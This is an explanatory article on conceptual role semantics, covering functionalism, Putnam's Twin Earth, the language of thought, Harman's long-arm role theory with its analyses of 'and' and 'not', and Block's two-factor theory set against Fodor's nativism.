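# Conceptual role semantics: whether the function of an inner state fixes what it means

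## What a theory of content has to explain

Conceptual role semantics is a theory in the philosophy of mind and language about what gives thoughts and words their meaning. Its central claim is that a thought, or a symbol inside a mind or a computer, means what it does because of the part it plays in perception, reasoning and decision. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics*, many philosophers see it as the main rival to theories that start from truth or reference.

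When a woman believes that water is wet, her belief is presumably some pattern of activity in her brain. Yet it is about a liquid found in rivers and taps, and it is correct or incorrect depending on what that liquid is like. Most patterns of activity in her body, such as those in her liver, are not about anything. A theory of content has to explain why this pattern in her brain is about water.

The content of a mental state is what it is about or says. If someone believes that water is wet, the content of her belief is that water is wet. Content differs from the attitude she takes to it, since she could also doubt or hope that water is wet. A representation is any inner state or symbol that has content. A concept is a reusable component of thoughts, so her concept of water is part of both this belief and her wish for a glass of water. Reference is the relation between a representation and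 the thing or kind it picks out. A truth condition is how the world must be for a thought or sentence to be true. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, John's belief that Paris is north of London is true if and only if Paris is north of London.

Two thoughts can have the same reference but differ in content. Table salt is sodium chloride, yet someone who knows both names may accept that table salt dissolves while doubting that sodium chloride does. This difference affects what the person will say and do. A theory of content also has to explain what gives a word its meaning. Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that an accompanying mental image or abstract object could not do this, because it would be one more sign whose own meaning would need explaining.

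### Two projects called semantics

Block (1997), in *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, distinguishes two kinds of semantics. Linguistic semantics studies particular expressions in particular languages and how their meanings combine, for example how the meaning of "John hopes angels exist" depends on the meaning of "angels exist". Metaphysical semantics studies what meaning is and what it is about a person that gives her words or thoughts meaning. A linguist can explain much about the sentence about angels without taking up the metaphysical question.

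Conceptual role semantics is one answer to the metaphysical question, alongside causal theories of reference and theories that explain meaning through evolution. It is little help to a linguist who wants to know how "hopes" works in English, though Block thinks it can remove bad assumptions. His example is an argument by Jerry Fodor, a philosopher of mind and a persistent critic of the theory. Fodor reasoned that to learn a word one must learn its definition, that hardly any words have definitions that are more than translations, and that people must therefore be born with a mental equivalent of most words, including "zipper". Conceptual role semantics does not require the first premise, because on this view a child can learn "zipper" by learning to use it.

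### Functionalism, and a weak and a strong claim about content

The theory grew out of functionalism, the doctrine that something is a thought, a desire or a pain because of the role it plays in a system, whatever the system is made of. Carburetors are also defined by their role, since anything that mixes fuel and air in an internal combustion engine is one.

Block (1996), in *What is Functionalism?*, works through a machine that keeps track of whether it has received an odd or an even number of "1"s. It has two states, S1 and S2. If it is in S1 and receives a "1", it outputs "Odd" and goes into S2. If it is in S2 and receives a "1", it outputs "Even" and returns to S1. Now ask what S1 is. The two rules are the whole answer, and one can write it down without using the name "S1" on the right-hand side (read "∃P" as "there is a state P"):

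x is in S1 = ∃P ∃Q [if x is in P and receives "1", x outputs "Odd" and enters Q; and if x is in Q and receives "1", x outputs "Even" and enters P; and x is in P]

Either gears or an electronic circuit could realize this state. Functionalists hold that mental states are like S1 in this respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) describes an early version of the doctrine on which believing that it will rain is partly a disposition to take an umbrella after looking at the weather report if one also wants to stay dry. The clause about wanting separates this view from behaviorism, which tried to tie each mental state directly to behavior. Behaviorism therefore had trouble with the man who believes it will rain and goes out without a coat because he likes singing in the rain.

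The functional role of a state consists of all its actual and possible causes and effects within a system. The possible ones matter because a real counter must be able to respond correctly to inputs it never receives. Suppose someone shouts "one" at a bucket of water twice. An ingenious observer could label the bucket's physical condition at the first shout "S1", label the heat it gives off "Odd", and carry on until the bucket seems to be counting. But Block points out that these labels don't guarantee how the bucket would respond to any other input.

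Functional role as a whole is too broad for a theory of meaning. Happy thoughts may strengthen the immune system, but that effect has nothing to do with what the thoughts mean. A conceptual role is the part of a functional role that concerns perception, inference, decision and action. Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, compares it to the culinary role of herring. Herring have many causes and effects, but only those connected with human dining belong to their culinary role.

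A weak claim is that a state has some content or other because it has a role in a person's psychology. A stronger claim is that this role fixes which content the state has, for example that snow melts rather than that grass grows. A philosopher can accept the weak claim and reject the stronger one.

Block notes that the weak claim motivates the "systems reply" to John Searle's Chinese Room argument. Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but produces sensible answers to Chinese questions by following rules for manipulating Chinese symbols. The man understands none of the Chinese, and Searle concluded that no computer understands language just by manipulating symbols. The systems reply is that understanding would belong to the whole system, which includes subsystems for perception, reasoning and decision, and that the man is only one part of it. This can hardly persuade Searle, though,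 because he denies that playing a role in a system is enough for content.

The best evidence for the strong claim comes from words that people can learn only together. Students of Newtonian mechanics learn "force", "mass" and "momentum" as a group, by solving problems with them, because these words can't be defined in terms the students already had. Logical words also support the claim. Anyone who infers a conjunction from its two parts, and each part from the conjunction, and finds those steps compelling without further argument, seems to have everything needed to mean "and".

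### From use to inference

The idea is older than functionalism. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein wrote that "the meaning of a word is its use in the language". This is too broad, since hammers and the word "abracadabra" have uses but no meaning. Wilfrid Sellars made the idea more precise by picking out one kind of use, use in inference. A thermostat responds reliably to cold, and a parrot could learn to squawk a word when the temperature drops, but neither understands its response. As Brandom presents Sellars's thought, this is because their responses have no place in the practice of making claims and giving reasons for them. Sellars also counted the transitions from perception into language and from language into action as part of use. Gauker (2025) objects that he never made clear what these moves and transitions are.

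Sellars tended to describe the moves as governed by rules. The later writers who gave the theory its present form mostly appealed instead to causes, that is, to what a symbol does or would do in a thinker's head. Gilbert Harman developed the view in a series of papers and a 1973 book. Sellars, in *Meaning as Functional Classification*, praised one of those papers, which distinguishes theories that treat language as the medium of thought from theories that begin with communication. Hartry Field published a version in 1977 that defines roles using probabilities. Cognitive scientists, among them William Woods, George Miller and Philip Johnson-Laird, arrived at much the same idea by thinking about what a computer does with a symbol, and called it "procedural semantics". Block found it odd that the philosophers and the cognitive scientists did not cite each other.

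### Twin Earth

The best-known problem for the strong claim arises because "water", unlike "and", picks out something in the world. Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, argued that two common assumptions cannot both be true. In his wording, as given in notes from the University of Vermont, the first is that grasping a meaning is a psychological state, and the second is that meaning determines extension, the set of things a term is true of. Together they imply that two people in the same psychological state must use a word for the same things.

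Putnam's counterexample is a planet called Twin Earth, which is just like Earth except that its lakes and taps contain XYZ, his abbreviation for a long chemical formula, instead of H2O. XYZ tastes like water, quenches thirst, and looks the same as water at ordinary temperatures and pressures. People there call it "water". Putnam considers two typical speakers, Oscar1 on Earth and Oscar2 on Twin Earth, in 1750, before chemists on either planet could have told the liquids apart. They may have the same feelings and interior monologue, and each believes the same things about what he calls "water". But Oscar1's word is true of H2O and Oscar2's word is true of XYZ. So a speaker's psychological state does not, on its own, determine what his word refers to.

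The claim about 1750 is the step most open to doubt. Perhaps "water" then applied to any clear drinkable liquid that fills lakes, and its meaning narrowed later, when chemistry arrived. Putnam answers that a person who points to a glass and says "this is water" means to include whatever is the same liquid as the stuff in the glass, and science may take a long time to discover what counts as the same liquid. On this view, an Englishman of 1750 who called XYZ "water" would have made a mistake that nobody could yet detect. Readers who do not share that judgment about the word will not find the case convincing.

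Human bodies are largely H2O, so the two Oscars in the story cannot be exact physical duplicates. Putnam's other examples do not have this problem. He admitted that he could not tell an elm from a beech and that he had the same concept of both. His word "elm" still referred to elms. On a Twin Earth where people had switched the two words, his exact double would have meant beeches by "elm".

If Putnam is right, two thinkers' inner states can have identical roles inside the body and still refer to different things, so we need to distinguish two kinds of content. Narrow content is the aspect of content that internal duplicates share whatever their surroundings. Wide content is the aspect that depends on what in the world a thinker's representations refer to. The Oscars' thoughts about "water" have the same narrow content but different wide contents. Thoughts can also have the same wide content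 but different narrow contents. If Ned Block thinks "I am in danger of being run over", his thought has the same wide content as "Ned Block is in danger of being run over", because both are about the same man and the same danger. But only the first is sure to make him jump out of the way, since he might have forgotten that he is Ned Block.

Wide content is what makes a belief true or false, but Block argues for keeping narrow content as well. He imagines a man whose trousers are on fire beside a swimming pool, and a twin in the same trouble beside a pool of XYZ. Both think "water puts out fires" and jump in, and it would be strange if psychology needed a separate explanation for each. Block also argues from how psychologists account for differences between people. Suppose half the passengers on a tour bus come from Earth and half from Twin Earth, and the two groups do not differ in genes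 or in anything that has ever stimulated their senses. If psychologists classified beliefs only by wide content, they would have to report a large difference in belief between the two groups, due to a factor that had made no difference to anyone's body.

That is a good reason to want a way of classifying beliefs that counts the passengers as alike. It does not show that what they share deserves to be called content, and Block admits this. Fodor accused him of a fallacy of subtraction: if you take away meaning's relation to the world, there may be nothing left that means anything. Block replies that the label hardly matters as long as the shared aspect helps to determine meaning. On his account it does, because it and the thinker's surroundings together determine reference. For example, every speaker uses the word "I" by the same rule, that it refers to whoever is speaking, so it refers to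 different people when different people say it.

Defenders of conceptual role semantics have answered the Twin Earth objection in two ways. Harman counted a state's relations to things in the world as part of its role, while Block and Field kept the role inside the head and added a separate relation of reference.

### The language of thought

All of this assumes that something in the head has the role. According to the language of thought hypothesis, which Harman helped to revive and Fodor defended at length in 1975, it is a sentence in a mental language, often called Mentalese. The meaning of a Mentalese sentence depends on what its words mean and how they are arranged. Believing that whales are mammals means having a sentence with that meaning stored in the right way, or, in the usual shorthand, in one's "belief box". When a person reasons from "whales are mammals" and "Moby Dick is a whale"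 to "Moby Dick is a mammal", having the first two sentences in the box causes the third to appear there.

The main arguments for the language of thought hypothesis start from what people can think. They seem able to form endlessly many new thoughts from a limited stock of concepts, and anyone who can think that Louise called Abdel can also think that Abdel called Louise. Both abilities are easy to explain if thoughts have parts that can recombine. Daniel Dennett described a case that fits less well. A programmer had remarked that a rival chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early", which was useful for beating the program, though nothing in the program stated any such rule. Fodor answered that the hypothesis covers only representations that play a causal role in a process of thought, and that a rule can govern such a process without the system storing it as a sentence. Porot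 and Mandelbaum (2025), in *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, report that defenders now mostly treat it as a working hypothesis, one of several about how minds store information, including others based on maps and vectors.

The hypothesis doesn't explain why a Mentalese word means what it does, and conceptual roles are meant to explain this. Block describes how an inner arrow could come to mean "if ... then". In the example, a system contains the sentence "Felix is a cat → Felix is an animal". If it also contains "Felix is a cat", it tends to write "Felix is an animal". If it instead contains "Felix is not an animal", it tends to write "Felix is not a cat" and to block "Felix is a cat". A question about whether Felix is an animal tends to start a search for "Felix is a cat". We can describe each of these tendencies by the shapes of the symbols, without saying what the symbols mean. A theory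 meant to explain meaning by roles needs such descriptions, because otherwise it would be using meaning to explain meaning.

### What it would be for content to be determinate

A complete description of a symbol's role might still fit more than one interpretation. Content is determinate if there is a fact about which of several rival interpretations is correct. Saul Kripke illustrated the problem with the plus sign. A person who answers "5" when asked for 57 + 65 may mean addition and have made a mistake. Or she may mean by "+" a function that matches addition everywhere except for this pair, where its value is 5, and then her answer is right. If her content is determinate, one of these descriptions is true of her and the other is false, even if nobody finds out which.

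This is different from vagueness. Putnam observed that "tree" has borderline cases, and that the line between clear and borderline cases is itself fuzzy. Even with that fuzzy boundary, the word could be determinately about trees rather than something else.

The machine that counts "1"s shows how a state's role might fail to fix what the state means. If both of its outputs were the same beep and neither state were marked as the starting state, S1 and S2 would fit exactly the same description, since in either one a "1" leads to a beep and to the other state. Nothing in the machine's rules would favor reading S1 as "an even number so far" and S2 as "an odd number so far" over the reverse. Restoring the outputs "Odd" and "Even" would settle which reading is right, but only for someone who already takes "Odd" to mean odd.

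## Harman: content as a role that reaches into the world

Gilbert Harman, a philosopher at Princeton, thought that a system's states could mean something without an outside reader, provided that the system uses those states in dealing with the things around it. He gave versions of this view in a 1973 book and a 1982 paper. Then Harman (1987), in *(Nonsolipsistic) conceptual role semantics*, put it as four claims:

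1. The contents of the thoughts and concepts that words can express determine what the words mean.
2. A thought's construction out of concepts determines its content.
3. A concept's functional role in a person's psychology determines the concept's content.
4. That functional role includes relations to things in the world, some of them past or future.

On Harman's account, the sentence "The apple is red" means what it does because people can use it to express the thought that the apple is red. That thought has its content because it consists of certain concepts in a certain arrangement. The concept of red has its content because of the role it plays when a person looks at things, draws conclusions and makes choices. This role has to include the concept's relations to red things. If roles included only what happens inside a person, Putnam's Twin Earth case would show that they don't determine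 the content of a concept like water.

"Nonsolipsistic" refers to the last claim. A solipsistic theory, in Harman's sense, treats a concept's role as wholly internal. Philosophers call a role "long-arm" if it includes things outside the system and "short-arm" if it stops at the system's inputs and outputs. Harman's view is a one-factor theory because he thinks a long-arm role fixes content without a separate relation of reference.

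### Calculation before communication

People use symbols in at least two ways. A shopkeeper calculates when she adds up a column of figures and communicates when she tells a customer the total. Wittgenstein's slogan that meaning is use leaves open which of these uses matters for meaning. Harman chose calculation, which he understood broadly as any thinking aimed at working something out.

One reason is that people can mean things by symbols that they never intend to show anyone. An engineer who invents a private notation to solve a problem can mean the load on a bridge by one of her symbols without wanting to tell anybody anything. This counts against Paul Grice's attempt to explain what a speaker means in terms of the speaker's intentions to communicate. Harman adds that the engineer means something by what she writes when she writes down her assumptions, but not when she writes down her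 result, because then she intends only to write whatever follows by the rules. The philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport objects, in *Holism, Conceptual-Role Semantics, and Syntactic Semantics*, that the result means what it does because she fixed the meanings of her symbols at the start. Harman could accept that, since he also calls the result meaningful. His point is about what she intended, and the symbols can have a meaning that she did not have in mind.

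Harman gives a more basic reason in *Reasoning, Meaning, and Mind* (1999). A person who communicates is usually passing on a thought, so a theory of communication assumes that thoughts have contents and can't also explain why they do.

Words like "hello" and "please" are awkward for this view because they seem to get their meaning from how people treat each other, and they do little in private thought. Harman suggests that "hello" might mean something like "I acknowledge your presence", but admits that this seems to leave something out. He is prepared to treat such words as a minor exception if no one finds a better analysis.

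### Why concepts have roles and most thoughts do not

The 1982 paper gave functional roles to both concepts and thoughts. The 1987 wording gives them to concepts, and thoughts get their content from the concepts they contain. Gilbert Ryle had observed that words have regular uses but sentences mostly don't, since people never use most of the possible sentences and use most of the rest only once. Harman says the same of thoughts. For example, the belief that you have bathed in Coca-Cola has a clear content but no regular role in anyone's thinking. Its content has to come from concepts, such as those of bathing and cola, that have regular roles in other thoughts.

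The cola belief may have a role after all, since a functional role includes possible effects as well as actual ones, but those possible effects depend on the roles of the belief's concepts. Anyone who held the belief would probably infer that she had been sticky afterwards, and she would do so because of what she knows about cola and bathing.

All of this requires thoughts to have something like parts. Brian Loar doubted that thoughts must have them. He imagined the belief that P and Q stored as a single unstructured symbol, with special rules linking it to P and to Q. Harman replied that this is not how we ordinarily think of belief. We suppose that people often accept a conclusion because it is an instance of a generalization they already accept, which requires them to respond to the generalization's structure. Harman found the question of whether concepts are literally parts of thoughts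 about as clear as the question of whether prime factors are literally parts of a number.

### The roles of "and" and "not"

Harman's account is most exact for logical concepts. He first separates logic, which concerns what implies what, from reasoning, which is a change in what a person believes or intends. A man might believe, for example, that the trains are running and that, if they are, his wife is home by now. These beliefs imply that she is home. But when he finds the house empty, the sensible response is to give up one of those beliefs.

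Implication still matters to reasoning, because people tend to respond to the implications they find obvious. Harman describes two relations of this kind, both of which hold for a particular thinker, S:

- P and R *immediately imply* Q for S only if accepting P and R gives S a strong disposition to accept Q too when the question of Q comes up. S may instead respond by giving up P or R.
- U and V are *immediately inconsistent* for S only if S has a strong disposition not to accept the two together. Someone who accepts U will tend not to accept V without first giving up U.

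With these he can describe what makes a concept the concept of conjunction. Suppose that a concept C joins two thoughts, P and Q, to form a third thought, C(P, Q). Then C expresses "and" if:

- P and Q together immediately imply C(P, Q); and
- C(P, Q) immediately implies P, and it immediately implies Q.

Suppose a woman has a mental symbol, #, that can join two thoughts, such as P, "the keys are in the drawer", and Q, "the drawer is locked". If she accepts P and Q separately, she readily accepts P # Q. If she accepts P # Q, she readily accepts P and readily accepts Q. If # works this way for all her thoughts, it means "and". It couldn't mean "or", because she wouldn't infer either half from "the keys are in the drawer or the drawer is locked". It couldn't mean "because" either. "The drawer is locked because the keys are in it" implies both halves, but someone can accept both halves without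 accepting that one explains the other.

Negation takes three clauses. A concept N that turns a thought P into a second thought, N(P), expresses "not" if:

- N(P) is obviously inconsistent with P;
- anything else that is obviously inconsistent with P immediately implies N(P); and
- anything that is obviously inconsistent with N(P) immediately implies P.

Suppose P is "this tile is red all over". The thought that the tile is green all over is inconsistent with P, so it satisfies the first clause. But "this tile is blue all over" is also inconsistent with P and does not imply that the tile is green, so the green thought fails the second clause and isn't the negation of P. "This tile is not red all over" passes, because both "green all over" and "blue all over" imply it.

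Harman credits the last clause to Scott Soames, who pointed out that the account needs it. Without it, the account would not distinguish the classical "not" from the "not" of intuitionistic logic, which some mathematicians prefer and in which refuting the denial of a claim does not in general prove the claim. The intuitionist's "not" satisfies the first two clauses but fails the last, because "it is not the case that P is not so" is inconsistent with "P is not so", yet the intuitionist will not always infer P from it. Harman finds it plausible that the two uses of "not" differ in meaning.

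Soames also objected that the thoughts "it is raining" and "I do not believe that it is raining" meet Harman's condition for immediate inconsistency, since hardly anyone would accept both at once. Yet they are consistent, because it often rains without a given person believing it. Harman concedes that his conditions are necessary but not sufficient. This matters more than he suggests, because a theory that explains "not" through inconsistency needs a complete account of what inconsistency is for a thinker.

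The other difficulty concerns probability. Suppose a person accepts whatever she thinks is at least 90 percent likely, and she thinks two unrelated claims are each 90 percent likely. Their conjunction is then only 81 percent likely, so she accepts both claims but not the conjunction they obviously imply. Harman answers that people don't and couldn't manage their beliefs this way, because the number of probabilities to track grows exponentially with the number of claims. Twenty unrelated claims have more than a million combinations of true and false. This is a good reason to doubt that people keep track of complete sets of probabilities. It helps less with a host who is confident of every name on a long guest list but suspects that the list contains a mistake. Harman would have to say that something else overrides the usual disposition in this case, which his account allows.

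### Colours, numbers and "because"

Few concepts depend on inference as heavily as "and" does. Harman thinks that even logical concepts may depend partly on perception, since a person can see that Pierre is not in the café. Colour concepts depend mainly on perception, but also on inference. Someone with the concept of green assumes that things usually keep their colour, can use greenness as a sign that certain fruits are unripe, and infers that if a thing is red in one place, it isn't also green there.

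Inference matters more for concepts of shape and number. The concept of a triangle involves some idea of what triangles look like, and the concepts of the smaller numbers involve being able to count things, but people use these concepts for much of their reasoning too. Inference matters even more for the concept "because". People often settle on a belief because it would best explain what they have noticed, and Harman thinks the part "because" plays in such reasoning makes it the concept it is. He leaves open whether anyone ever directly perceives that one thing happened because of another.

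### Why the role includes the world

In the simplest case, an animal perceives something as food if it treats it as food, for example by eating it. Sometimes it eats something that isn't food, and to the animal this may be just like eating real food. Harman argues that we can call this a mistake only because we specify the function of the animal's concept by reference to real food, not to whatever seems to be food.

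Harman had made the same point in 1973 about a radar aimer, a device that uses radar signals to aim guns at enemy planes. Its inner states represent the planes' positions because radar waves bounce off the planes, the device calculates where the planes will be, and the guns fire there. The states still represent planes when the guns miss. They also represent planes when the device is on a laboratory bench with no radar or guns attached, as long as the engineers testing it think of it as connected in the usual way. Nobody who assumed different normal surroundings could describe the device as representing planes.

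Harman also argues that without constraints from outside, anything could count as having any system of inner roles, so we could treat a pane of glass as having all of Albert Einstein's thoughts. This seems too quick, because a defender of purely inner roles can reply that nothing guarantees how the glass would respond to other inputs. The bucket that appeared to count "1"s failed for the same reason. The argument from mistakes is better, because two creatures could have the right inner dispositions and still differ in what would count as an error.

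The concepts of red and danger illustrate the two ends of a long-arm role, perception and action. A concept is the concept of red partly because it is involved in perceiving red objects. Harman imagines a planet where the sky is yellow but people call it "blue". Their word expresses a concept of yellow, since that concept normally helps them perceive yellow things. The concept of danger is tied more to action. It is the concept of danger partly because of how thoughts containing it affect what a person does. Block objects that roles of this sort already contain a theory of reference.

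### A traveller and a novice

Harman argues that what "water" refers to, unlike what "here" refers to, doesn't simply depend on where the thinker is. He imagines a traveller from Earth who lands on an ocean of XYZ on Twin Earth, looks around, and concludes that there is water everywhere. Her belief is false, but the locals beside her, looking at the same ocean, have a true belief that they would put in the same words. Since they are all in the same place, location can't explain the difference.

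In Harman's view, the difference is that a concept's content depends on its role in a *normal* context, and the normal context for her concept is still Earth. If she stays long enough, Twin Earth will become the normal context and her thoughts will be about XYZ. There is no exact moment when this happens, and for a while either interpretation will be equally fair. Harman also accepts that if an exact duplicate of an English speaker formed by chance in outer space, it would be arbitrary whether to say that her "water" thoughts were about H2O or XYZ.

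Harman's account depends heavily on the idea of a normal context, but he gives no rule for identifying one. We can appeal to what the designers wanted for the radar aimer, but for an animal or a person he mostly relies on cases where the answer seems obvious.

Putnam admitted that he could not tell an elm from a beech. This raises a different problem, because nothing in his own perception or action connected his concept with elms in particular. In Harman's discussion, which uses oaks and elms, a botanist has a concept of oaks because she can recognize them and knows what distinguishes them, and her word "oak" gets its meaning from that concept. A novice who picks up the word from people like her can use it to refer to oaks, and his concept gets its content from his word. He can therefore wonder whether there are any oaks in his garden, though his concept is poorer than hers.

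The novice's thought gets its content from a word, which reverses the order in Harman's first claim. Harman can allow this because the chain still ends with someone whose concept does not depend on the word. But it means that the role of one person's concept can include what goes on in other people's minds.

### Knowing a truth condition

Harman argues against the view that to understand a sentence is to know its truth condition. On Donald Davidson's version of this view, a speaker understands "snow is white" because she knows that it is true if and only if snow is white. Harman replies that to know this, she must have some way of representing to herself that snow is white. If she uses the English words "snow is white", the explanation is circular, since it assumes that she already understands them. If she uses a sentence of Mentalese, the explanation avoids this circularity, but something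 has to give the Mentalese sentence its meaning. Appealing to her knowledge of that sentence's truth condition would require yet another set of symbols. She must therefore understand some symbols without matching them to anything else, and Harman proposes that understanding these consists in being able to think with them.

Someone can also know a sentence's truth condition without understanding the sentence. David Wiggins's example is Lewis Carroll's line "All mimsy were the borogoves." Anyone who knows what "true" means can state the line's truth condition just by repeating it. Harman thinks we don't understand the line because we have no grasp of what would be evidence for it or what would follow from it.

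Harman grants that we can learn something about meaning from theories of truth. The rule that "P and Q" is true just when P and Q are both true is informative because it shows what a conjunction implies. Davidson's analysis of action sentences helps in the same way. Davidson takes "John walks in the rain" to mean that there is an event which is a walk by John and is in the rain, and this explains why the sentence implies "John walks". But the analysis doesn't explain what events are or how anyone would find out that one had occurred. Harman concludes that a theory of truth leaves most of the meaning of words outside logic unexplained.

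The regress is a serious problem for anyone who says that understanding consists in *knowing* truth conditions, but it does not refute the view that a thought has its content because it has a truth condition, whether or not the thinker knows that condition. For example, a Mentalese word might refer to snow because snow regularly causes it, and the thinker would need no further symbol to represent that connection. Harman relies on the same kind of point, since he does not require people to know the roles of their own concepts.

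### Loewer's comments and the inner part of a role

Barry Loewer commented on Harman's 1982 paper in the same journal. According to Harman, Loewer thought that including relations to the outside world was an important revision of an earlier, purely internal theory. Harman denied that there had been any such revision. He said the theory descended from a behaviorism that usually described stimuli and responses in terms of the environment, and that both Sellars, in 1954, and Harman himself, in his 1973 book, had included relations to the outside world.

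The radar aimer example supports Harman's claim as far as 1973 is concerned, but Loewer's impression is understandable. Harman's 1974 essay describes a thought as a psychological state with a role in a system that sensory input modifies and that influences action. The essay does mention effects on the environment, but a reader could take the role to begin with sensory input and end with bodily movement. The two main claims of the 1982 paper don't mention the outside world, though Rapaport finds the relations to it a few pages later.

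Rapaport thinks Harman should have left out connections to the outside world. His example is Cassie, a computer model of a mind whose thoughts are nodes in a network. He holds that she understands "round" through the place of its node among the others. Only an outside observer could compare that node with round things, so Cassie can't learn anything about her own words from the comparison. This is a fair point about what Cassie can know, but it counts against Harman only if thinkers must have access to whatever gives their thoughts content. If Putnam is right, nobody in 1750 had that kind of access to what made "water" refer to H2O.

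Harman also rejected theories that combine an inner role with a separate account of how the surroundings turn it into content. One objection was that there is no natural border between inner and outer, since it might lie at the skin, the nerve endings, the brain or some central part of the brain. That objection is weak, because a somewhat arbitrary border can still be useful. His other objection was that for most concepts we can describe the inner role only by mentioning things outside. Logical concepts are an exception, as Block's arrow for "if ... then" illustrates. But a similar description for the concept of food would have to pick out its inner role without mentioning anything that an animal eats.

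## Block and Field: an inner role plus an outer reference

Block accepted that it would be hard to describe inner roles without mentioning what the symbols mean, but he thought it no harder than other tasks philosophers had taken on, such as explaining reference purely in terms of causes. His two-factor theory, which resembles Field's, therefore divides a sentence's meaning into an inner component, its short-arm role, and an outer component, which is what its words refer to and what would make it true. In one of Block's examples, "Superman flies" and "Clark Kent flies" have the same outer component because Superman is Clark Kent, but their inner components differ because someone who accepts the first sentence may be astonished by the second.

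Block leaves open which theory explains the outer component, and a causal theory of reference would work. He also allows for a third, social component, because what a patient means by "arthritis" may depend on how other people use the word.

Block uses the outer component to answer one of Fodor's objections. Some cognitive scientists had described meanings as procedures for manipulating symbols inside a computer. Fodor compared this to claiming that "Did Napoleon win at Waterloo?" means "find out whether a certain sentence occurs in a certain book in the New York Public Library". On that reading, the question would be about a book, not Napoleon. Block replies that no inner procedure has to connect the name with the man, because the outer component does. Whether the inner component determines the outer one is a separate dispute.

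### Roles that stop at the skin

A short-arm role begins with sensory stimulation, or with the signals the sense organs send inward. It ends with bodily movements, or with signals from the part of the brain that controls them. Block includes these signals so that his account allows a brain without a body to have thoughts.

The inner arrow in "Felix is a cat → Felix is an animal" has a role of this kind. Even in a world without cats, a system could have all the tendencies that make the arrow mean "if ... then", so the arrow's role can be described without mentioning anything outside the system.

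We can learn a lot about the arrow from these tendencies but almost nothing about "cat", because "Felix is a dog → Felix is an animal" would produce exactly parallel ones. On Block's view, a word's role is its contribution to the roles of all the sentences that contain it, so the role of "cat" must include many other connections, some of them with perception. Nobody has written out such a role for an ordinary noun.

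A word's conceptual role leaves out many of the word's effects, just as the culinary role of herring leaves out any effect herring have on penguins. For example, it leaves out how newsprint affects the things people wrap in it. It may also leave out speed. Two people can mean the same thing even if one takes longer than the other to get from the same premise to the same conclusion.

The comparison with herring makes picking out a symbol's conceptual role look easier than it is. We can pick out the culinary effects of herring because we already know what dining is. To pick out a symbol's conceptual role, we have to know which brain processes are inferences, and we can't tell by checking whether the meanings of the symbols fit together. Block sees that his descriptions must not rely on meanings, but he shows how to give such descriptions only in simple cases like the arrow.

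Spoken and written words have roles too, through their effects on inner symbols. Suppose someone types "3 + 4" into a computer that calculates in binary. The machine converts the numbers to 11 and 100, adds them to get 111, and displays "7". If we ignore the conversions, "3" has the same role as "11". Block suggests that an English word and its Mentalese counterpart have the same role in this sense. Even in a closed book, the word "cat" has a role because of the effects it has when someone reads it.

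### Eight things to explain

Block argues for the theory mainly from what it could explain. He lists eight things that he wants from a theory of meaning. It should explain:

1. how meaning relates to reference and truth;
2. what makes meaningful expressions meaningful;
3. why what an expression means depends on the system of representation it belongs to;
4. how the meaning of a sentence depends on the meanings of its words;
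5. how a brain can grasp a meaning, and how this can have physical effects;
6. how the meaning of inner symbols, which nobody has to read, relates to the meaning of words on a page;
7. how a word's meaning relates to knowing, learning and using the word;
8. why one aspect of meaning matters for reference and another for explaining what people do.

Block admits that he chose this list to make his theory look good. He doesn't fault theories in linguistics for leaving most of these things unexplained, since those theories serve other purposes.

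**Dependence on a system.** Suppose two machines read the string CDAOTG. One reads only the odd-numbered letters and gets "CAT", while the other reads only the even-numbered letters and gets "DOG". Nothing about the marks makes one reading better than the other. The difference lies in what each machine does with them. The same is true of single letters, since one school might teach children to read a mark as an "A" and another might teach them to read it as an "H".

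Block uses this point against some psychologists. David Premack, who studied reasoning in chimpanzees, found that they could match AA with BB rather than AB. He concluded that their concept of sameness could not be a picture, because AA doesn't look like BB. Block replies that a picture of twins could stand for any pair of identical things, as long as the processes using it ignored everything else about it. In the same way, a drawing of an equilateral triangle can stand for triangles in general.

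This is a good argument against looking for meaning in the marks alone, but a weaker one for inner roles in particular, because a causal theory of reference can also explain why the same marks mean different things in different systems. Different things may have caused people to use the marks in each system.

Block holds that "cat" is meaningful because it has an appropriate conceptual role, whereas the nonsense word "glurg" has none. He does not deny that "the cat is asleep" has a truth condition and "the glurg is asleep" does not, but he thinks citing this difference only postpones the question, because we then want to know what gives the first sentence its truth condition. His own explanation ends with causes and effects. Asking why a symbol has the effects it has is like asking why a gene has the effects it has, and science can look for the answer.

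The weak point is the word "appropriate". "Glurg" can also affect a person's thinking, since seeing it might make her wonder whether it is a misprint. Block needs a way to separate such effects from those that give a word meaning, but he does not provide a general one.

If Block had such a theory, it would also help explain how grasping a meaning can have physical effects. He imagines someone who wins a trip to the Catskills on a quiz show by knowing what "transmogrify" means. A meaning seems to be an abstract object, and it is hard to see how an abstract object could cause someone to take a trip. On this view, grasping the meaning consists in having a symbol with a certain causal role in one's brain, which can affect what the contestant says.

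**Learning without definitions.** Fodor's argument that people are born with most of their concepts is the best test of the theory's account of learning. In Block's fuller version of it, the argument runs as follows:

1. To learn a word is to form and test hypotheses about what it means.
2. A learner can state such a hypothesis only by defining the word in terms she already has.
3. Hardly any words have definitions in simpler terms. Even "try to catch" is not quite right for "chase".
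4. So someone who learns "chase" must form the hypothesis that it means the same as a single Mentalese word, CHASE.
5. So she had the concept before she learned the word, and the same goes for most words.

Block finds the conclusion unacceptable for words like "enzyme" and "transistor", because it implies that either evolution somehow foresaw modern science or science can progress only by using concepts that people happen to have been born with. In the second case, Block would expect someone tinkering with a device to eventually produce another that no human being could understand, leaving us like a two-year-old who suspects that his father is hiding inside the telephone.

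He rejects the second step, and his example is the vocabulary of physics, which has to be learned as a whole. In his first physics course, he learned how the new words were related to one another and to some old ones and, most importantly, how to get the right numbers in answer to problems. A student might learn, for example, that doubling the force on a cart doubles its acceleration, and that doubling the cart's mass as well brings the acceleration back to what it was. A student who can use many such facts to work out what carts will do has learned the word "force", even though neither of these facts defines it.

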